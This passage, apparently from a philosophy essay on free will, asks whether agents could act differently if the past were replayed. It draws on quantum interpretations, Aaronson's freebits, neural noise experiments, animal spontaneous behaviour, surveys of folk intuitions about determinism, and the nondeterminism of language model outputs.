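| The player's exact state and program | Loses every round | Loses every round | Breaks even |

Unlike a pseudo-random sequence, true randomness therefore protects a player against an opponent who knows everything about her. Even replaying the whole game would not help such an opponent, because the next run might go differently.

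The opponent must also keep the prediction secret. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a machine built to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts it will do. Such a machine is physically possible in a deterministic universe, and even a being that knew the universe's whole state could not tell the machine a correct prediction. So a player whose moves are determined can still defeat any prediction she hears before she moves, and she needs real chance only against predictions she doesn't hear.

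Daniel Dennett argues in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that this difference hardly matters to what an agent can do. He imagines two chess programs that use pseudo-random numbers and play each other thousands of times on one computer. If someone restarts the computer from the same state, the whole series repeats, move for move. If one program wins most of the games, the explanation lies in its design, perhaps in how well it searches for good moves, and it would be the same if the numbers came from radioactive decay.

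Suppose that the better program lost a game because it failed to castle. Could it have castled? It will fail to in every exact replay. Dennett recommends looking at games that differ slightly, for example in one of the random digits. If the program often castles in those, it was able to castle and the failure was a lapse. If it never does, the fault lies in its design. This is the conditional reading again. Someone who wanted to improve the program would need to know whether it could have castled in this sense, but an incompatibilist will say that we need to know something else before blaming somebody.

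The value of randomness in matching pennies doesn't help the libertarian much either. The best player controls the odds but leaves each move to chance, because choosing which side to show would risk creating a pattern. Chance protects her by removing her control over the individual move, and critics say it would also remove Alice's control over whether she lies or tells the truth.

Dennett compared two lotteries. One draws the winning number after selling the tickets, and the other draws it beforehand and seals it in an envelope. Both are fair as long as nobody looks inside. If determinism is true, he suggested, it is as if all the draws in our lives took place long ago and we open the envelopes as we go. A player who chose her moves in matching pennies from a list of random digits drawn in advance would do as well as one who generated the digits during play with a Geiger counter, unless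 her opponent had read the list. Libertarians may still object that the list had already settled every move, but her winnings would give them no reason to care about that.

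## Is there evidence that real agents could have gone either way?

No instrument can record the exact state of a living brain, let alone restore it, so researchers can't rerun a person's decision the way anyone can restart two chess programs from the same state. Psychologists can only repeat a question, and a volunteer who answers it again remembers the first time, so the two answers don't follow the same past.

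Suppose experimenters show a volunteer the same faint light 100 times and he reports seeing it 60 times. Perhaps one brain state can lead to either answer, or perhaps his brain was in a slightly different state each time and each state fixed one answer. If recordings of his brain just before each flash let the experimenters predict 90 of the answers, much of the variation came from differences they had not measured before. The other ten answers may have the same explanation, or they may be undetermined. More recordings can't settle this, because a determinist can always suppose one more unmeasured difference, so evidence about whether a replay could go differently has to be indirect.

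### What a replay would give in quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is the best reason to doubt determinism, since it usually predicts only the probabilities of results. For example, a single particle of light that meets a half-silvered mirror has an even chance of passing through. Suppose Nora can't decide whether to admit her mistake, and resolves to do so if a detector behind such a mirror clicks. Whether replays from just before the light arrives could have different outcomes depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

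| Interpretation | What happens at the mirror | What replays would give |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | One of the two results occurs by chance | Nora owns up in about half |
| Bohm's theory | The particle's exact starting position determines its path | The same result every time |
| Many-worlds | Both results occur, in separate branches of the world | Both results every time |

Bohm's theory is deterministic, but it looks random in practice because nobody can find out the starting positions precisely enough. Bohm's theory and the many-worlds interpretation make the same predictions as textbook quantum mechanics. Collapse theories predict tiny differences, and experiments have ruled out some versions but not all. So we don't yet know from physics whether any replay could go differently.

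The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic, because the complete state of the world fixes the complete later state, which includes both branches. In every replay, one of Nora's successors owns up and the other keeps quiet. Although two actions follow from the same past, this doesn't give libertarians what they want, because the earlier Nora had no power to bring about one action rather than the other.

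If a collapse theory is true, some human actions certainly could have gone differently, because people can tie what they do to a quantum device, as Nora does here. This does little to help libertarians, since she has let the behavior of a photon determine what she does. They need openness in the process by which she makes up her own mind.

### Aaronson's freebits

Unpredictability might also come from the way the universe began, a possibility Scott Aaronson sketches in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. His proposal uses *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. He defines a *freebit* as a qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) whose most complete possible physical description still leaves Knightian uncertainty. Some qubits may have carried uncertainty about the universe's initial quantum state ever since the Big Bang. If a brain magnified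 the effects of such qubits, nobody could predict the person's choices, or even give reliable odds.

Aaronson raises the objection that one observer's freebit might be an ordinary qubit to someone better informed. He answers that the uncertainty must go back to the initial state, so that nobody in the universe could have the missing information. This rules out many candidates. For example, a laser's output may drift in a way nobody foresaw, but somebody could measure the drift and then predict the output. The output would then no longer be uncertain in the required way, even if freebits caused the drift.

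Freebits don't require chancy laws. If the laws are deterministic, a replay that restored the initial state, freebits included, would go the same way every time. The proposal therefore doesn't meet the rollback incompatibilists' requirement, and it fits better with the view that the microscopic past need not be fixed. There is no evidence that freebits exist or that brains magnify them. Aaronson calls the proposal the only picture he can think of that is consistent with current physics.

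### Noise in the brain

A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or *spike*, when its voltage passes a threshold. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it may release a chemical signal. At many synapses in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, a spike often releases nothing. The channels that let charged atoms into the cell also open and close irregularly. Neuroscientists call this variation *noise*.

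In 1995 the neuroscientists Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski ran something close to a replay on living cells by repeatedly injecting the same electrical current into single neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the spikes varied from trial to trial, but when it fluctuated as natural signals do, the spikes recurred at nearly the same moments, often within a millisecond. The mechanism that produces spikes is therefore fairly reliable, which suggests that much of the brain's noise arises at synapses.

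But a small disturbance can spread. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in one neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to. If those spikes have similar effects, a chance event at a single synapse could soon alter the detailed activity of a large network. That doesn't show that the event could alter a decision, because a decision presumably depends on the combined activity of many neurons, and small differences may cancel out. Noise is most likely to matter when the brain is close to a tipping point.

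Some experiments on simple movements suggest that random brain activity affects when people act. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked, and found that electrical activity in the brain began to build up slowly about half a second before the movement. Many readers took this to mean that the decision had already been made. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the build-up is mostly random fluctuation. In their model, a weak urge to move keeps brain activity near a threshold, and noise determines exactly when the activity crosses it.

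Nora's choice is different, because she has reasons for both options. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. In some trials the choice decided which charity would receive $1,000, and in others each charity would get $500 whatever the person chose. The build-up appeared before the arbitrary choices and was absent before those that mattered. Noise may still influence serious decisions in some other way, but the best evidence that noise triggers actions comes from actions that people have no reason to perform at one moment rather than another. This evidence fits Steward's theory, which requires only that the timing or manner of an action could have varied, but it is much less useful to libertarians who require the choice itself to be open.

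"Noise" also means variation that a model leaves unexplained, which need not be objective chance. A model with a random term can describe a deterministic brain very well. Much neural noise comes from the thermal motion of molecules. In 2014 the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips argued that collisions magnify quantum uncertainty so quickly that the randomness in this motion, and even in a coin toss, is quantum in origin. If they are right, the past leaves neural noise undetermined on collapse theories and determines it on Bohm's theory, while on the many-worlds interpretation every possible outcome occurs. More data about neurons won't decide between these interpretations.

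### Flies with nothing to look at

In a well-known experiment, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) removed the stimulus altogether. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, they observed that animals behave variably even when their surroundings stay the same, and asked whether the brain turns input into output, with some random noise added, or generates variety itself.

Researchers tethered fruit flies inside an evenly backlit cylinder. A fly could beat its wings and try to turn, and a sensor continuously measured the force of each attempt. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, which analyses fly data of this kind, describes three groups. One saw a blank white surface, and its attempts to turn changed nothing. Another could steer by a single black stripe, which moved as the fly tried to turn. The third could also turn its surroundings,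 which had an even pattern of dashes and no landmark.

Maye and colleagues found a fractal order in the turns of flies facing a blank wall, meaning that the pattern looked similar over short and long stretches of time. It resembled a *Lévy flight*, a kind of movement in which many short steps alternate with occasional very long ones. If the flies' brains only added noise to their responses, the turns should have been random. The later analysis also reports low randomness in the behaviour of flies without stimuli.

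Larval zebrafish behave in a comparable way. According to *Brain-wide mapping of neural activity controlling zebrafish exploratory locomotion*, fish in uniform surroundings make a swimming movement about every 1.2 seconds, and turn several times in one direction before switching to the other. Long runs would be much rarer if a fish chose each direction as if by flipping a fair coin. So an observer can predict a fish's next turn better by knowing its last turn than by knowing only its surroundings.

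These results are good evidence that animals don't merely react, and Steward could fairly cite them when she calls animals sources of their own movement. But they aren't evidence that a fly could have turned the other way with everything the same. Maye and colleagues ask whether the variation reflects an "indeterminacy" trait, which here means that the stimulus doesn't fix the behaviour, though the fly's internal state might still fix it.

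Like a pseudo-random generator, a brain could behave irregularly without any chance in it. Suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat. This rule involves no chance, but sequences that start from 0.3 and 0.300001 will have nothing in common after about twenty steps. A brain that worked like this would behave differently whenever its starting state differed by an amount too small to measure. No statistical test on a finite record of turns could reliably distinguish it from a brain in which chance played a part. A test can rule out particular models of chance, such as independent coin tosses, but other models of chance will always fit the record.

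### Does choosing feel open?

Some libertarians think our experience of choosing gives us better evidence than any experimenter has. Timothy O'Connor wrote in 1995 that it seems to him that he could have decided differently "in an unconditional sense", and that we should trust such experiences unless we have strong reasons not to. Compatibilists have long disputed this description of the experience. John Stuart Mill said that when he imagines having chosen otherwise, he always imagines some difference in what he knew or wanted.

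In a 2004 survey, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult decision and say what they meant by "I could have chosen otherwise". Most said they meant that they would have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as the considerations that came to mind. In *Phenomenal Abilities*, Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) doubted that this settled the matter. The survey asked about past decisions, when the experience had faded, and about difficult ones, which people may describe in ways that express their commitment. Luther, for example, could have said "I can do no other" to express his commitment and still felt that it was up to him whether to recant.

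They therefore asked people to imagine riding a sled towards a fork in a snowy path, and to say whether it felt as if they could go either left or right. Nearly everyone said it did. They then used replays to teach these people what determinism means. If determinism is true and we replayed the past right up until Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, it would erupt again. If we replayed the past up until Barack Obama chose Joe Biden as his running mate, including everything going through Obama's mind, he would choose Biden again. Only people who passed a test on this were asked the main question, which was whether, if determinism is true, there was "something mistaken" about how the decision had felt.

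People generally said that determinism contradicted their feeling that they could choose either way. Further studies found the same for real and imagined choices, past and present choices, and moral and trivial ones. But people did not think determinism contradicted merely not knowing what they would do. So the feeling they reported was apparently more than uncertainty about the future.

This is better evidence than philosophers' reports of their own experience, but the training may explain part of the result. People learned that, according to determinism, Obama's choice "had to happen". Someone may take this to mean that Obama could not have chosen anyone else even if he had wanted to, which would naturally seem to conflict with the feeling at the fork. A compatibilist would object that determinism doesn't imply this.

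Even if choices do feel open given exactly the same past, the feeling is weak evidence that they are. Nobody experiences the exact state of their own brain, so nobody can feel that a different choice is compatible with it. Like the refund program, a person has to represent several options to compare them, even if only one is possible. Clara would also feel that her bet was open while the hidden device was making it for her. O'Connor is right that we normally trust experience without proof, but we also expect a trustworthy experience to differ when the facts differ. The feeling at the fork would apparently be the same whether or not the world was deterministic.

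### What people say about replayed universes

If everyone agreed that a person who does the same thing in every replay is not free, this would support the rollback incompatibilist's account of what "free" means, though it wouldn't show that anyone is free. Kane and other incompatibilists have claimed that ordinary people start out as incompatibilists.

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, tested this on students at Florida State University who had never taken a college philosophy course. One group read about a universe that is repeatedly re-created from the same starting conditions, with the same laws, so that everything must happen the same way each time. In every re-creation, a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace and does so. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to notice that Jill always makes the same decision. Other students read about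 a computer that predicts Jeremy's actions from the laws and the state of the world before his birth, or about identical twins whose genes and upbringing cause all their values.

| Scenario | Acted of own free will | Deserves blame or praise |
|---|---|---|
| Re-created universe: Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Computer: Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Computer: Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
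| Computer: Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | Not asked |
| Twins: Fred keeps a wallet he found | 76% | 60% |
| Twins: Barney returns one | 76% | 64% |

Most of these students did not think that freedom requires replays to vary. Nahmias and colleagues think this removes a presumption in favour of incompatibilism, though they don't conclude that incompatibilism is false. Incompatibilists add a requirement for freedom that compatibilists don't, so they need an argument for it if common sense doesn't support it. This is fair, but the Consequence Argument is such an argument, and people may not realise what their own beliefs imply.

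Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, found the opposite by asking a more general question. They described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, so if everything was the same up until John decided to have French fries, he *had* to decide to have them. Universe B is the same except that human decisions don't have to happen as they do. More than 90 percent of the students thought B was more like our universe. When the researchers asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86 percent said no.

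Other students read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 percent said he was fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe suggest that people hold an incompatibilist theory but that anger at a vivid crime overrides it. A shorter version of the story, in which Bill stabs his family, lowered the figure to 50 percent. Emotion can't be the whole explanation, though, since 79 percent of the students in Florida said Jeremy went jogging of his own free will.

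### Did they understand the question?

More recent work casts doubt on both results. In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis gave 292 people the descriptions of the two universes and 272 others the computer story. The computer story produced much the same result as before, with 76 percent saying that Jeremy acted freely. The responses to the two universes were different from before, as 58 percent said that people in Universe A could be blameworthy, and participants split almost evenly on which universe was more like ours.

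The researchers also tested for three misunderstandings of determinism: that it makes our wants and beliefs irrelevant to what we do, that the same things would happen whatever the past had been, and that the same past could still lead to something else. About 81 percent of participants made at least one of these mistakes, even though all had passed a simpler test. The belief that someone in Universe A could still have done otherwise was closely associated with the belief that people there have free will.

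That figure probably overstates the problem. People were counted as mistaken if they agreed that it was not up to John whether to eat the fries, which many incompatibilists think follows from determinism. They were also counted as mistaken if they agreed that John could have decided against the fries even though his decision was completely caused, which Lewis and many other compatibilists believe. Some of these people may have understood determinism and taken a side in the debate. A more lenient test based on average answers still gave a failure rate of 70 percent. The clearest mistake was agreeing that decisions in Universe A could have been different even with everything leading up to them exactly the same, because the description of Universe A rules this out.

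Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono, in *Folk Intuitions about Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, tried to prevent such mistakes by describing replays more vividly, in text and in a video. In Universe A, a man named Taro decides to eat French fries every time the universe is re-created, while in Universe B he might have chocolate, pudding or beer instead on another run. They tested 999 Japanese adults, some of whom read Nichols and Knobe's original description.

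Neither the new text nor the video improved understanding much. Only 22 percent of people passed a loose test of understanding, and about 1 percent passed a strict one. Most understood that a murderer in Universe A couldn't have done anything else. The common mistake was to think that his wants and beliefs had no effect on what he did. People who passed the loose test were more likely to say that he acted freely than those who failed it. People who read or watched the replay version were also more willing to call him free than those who read the original. The strongest predictor of holding him responsible was wanting to see him punished.

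Inarimori and colleagues also suggest that replays may be a poor way to explain determinism. A universe could unfold the same way in every replay without having to, just as ten thousand walks down Divinity Avenue would not prove that taking Oxford Street was impossible. Their text does say that everything *must* happen in the same way, but a reader may notice the repetition and overlook "must". This is a problem for every study that uses replays, including the one about Jill.

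### Two intuitions in one person

In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019) asked people in many countries whether a person in a deterministic universe can have free will. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe (2026) reanalysed the answers of the 5,268 participants and found them divided about equally, with a similar split in each region of the world. He doubts that half of humanity are compatibilists and half incompatibilists. When Deery and colleagues let people rate statements from each side separately, most agreed with both. Knobe concludes that one person typically has both intuitions and has to pick one when a survey allows a single answer, though he admits that the evidence is indirect.

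Samuel Murray, one of the researchers who found the misunderstandings, takes similar data to show instead that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism at all. In the comments on Knobe (2025), *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, he points out that some participants agree both that a person will act in a certain way no matter what and that there was a slight chance the person would not, even with everything the same. Knobe replies that philosophers feel the same conflict and just spend longer on it. Murray accepts that contradictory answers alone can't decide between these views. On either view, the surveys don't support the claim that ordinary people side with rollback incompatibilism or with its opponents. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, Lam and Yeung's review of 36 studies with 10,176 participants, also found the results on determinism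 inconclusive.

Knobe notes that people tend to say that in a deterministic universe, what a person does would not depend on her beliefs and values, but a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. They seem to think that determinism would disrupt the way people normally work but not the way computers do.

### Rewinding a machine

Computers, if they are agents, are also the only agents on which anyone can run the replay test, as with the refund program. Even so, variation in a computer's output can mislead people. Engineers can set a language model, a program that writes text one piece at a time, to always choose the piece it calculates to be most probable. Its output should then never vary, but in practice it does. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one such model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. They found that the server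 was processing the request alongside varying numbers of other people's requests, which changed the order of some sums and so the rounding of the results. After they rewrote the arithmetic to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. Someone who saw only the questions and answers might have taken the variation for chance. A psychologist studying a person is in much the same position, and can't rework the underlying process to check.

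Aaronson thinks that the possibility of copying and rewinding may mark a real difference between people and AI systems. The *no-cloning theorem* of quantum mechanics rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Digital software escapes this limit because only its ones and zeros matter, and anyone can read those without disturbing them. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, he asks whether the brain has a similar digital layer, so that a copy of its large-scale structure would capture everything relevant to the person's thought. If it does, someone might one day copy Nora and run her decision again. This would be impossible if her choices depend on microscopic details that nobody can copy.

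In a 2024 lecture called *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he applied this to creative work. A user can rewind an AI system and ask for another poem as many times as she likes, but a human poet's choices happen once and can't be undone. He suggested that this might be a reason to value what people do even if AI systems matched them at every task.

One objection is that engineers could remove the difference by connecting an AI system to something unpredictable. Aaronson imagines a program that consults a gerbil in a box whenever it needs to choose at random. Nobody could predict this program, but it seems absurd to say that the gerbil makes it free. He answers that one could replace the gerbil with another without affecting the program's intelligence, whereas it is far from obvious that anyone could remove whatever makes a brain unpredictable without damaging the person's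 thinking.

That answer describes a possible difference, but nobody knows whether it exists. If synaptic noise only adds small disturbances to what a brain computes, it is like the gerbil. To establish this, neuroscientists would have to show that they could replace the noise with a pseudo-random substitute and leave the person's thinking intact, which nobody can yet do.

Even if Aaronson is right about copying, it wouldn't follow that people could have gone either way. An engineer can copy a program connected to a radioactive source, and its reruns will still vary if radioactive decay is a matter of chance. Nobody could copy a person whose choices depended on freebits, but an exact replay might still lead to the same choice every time.
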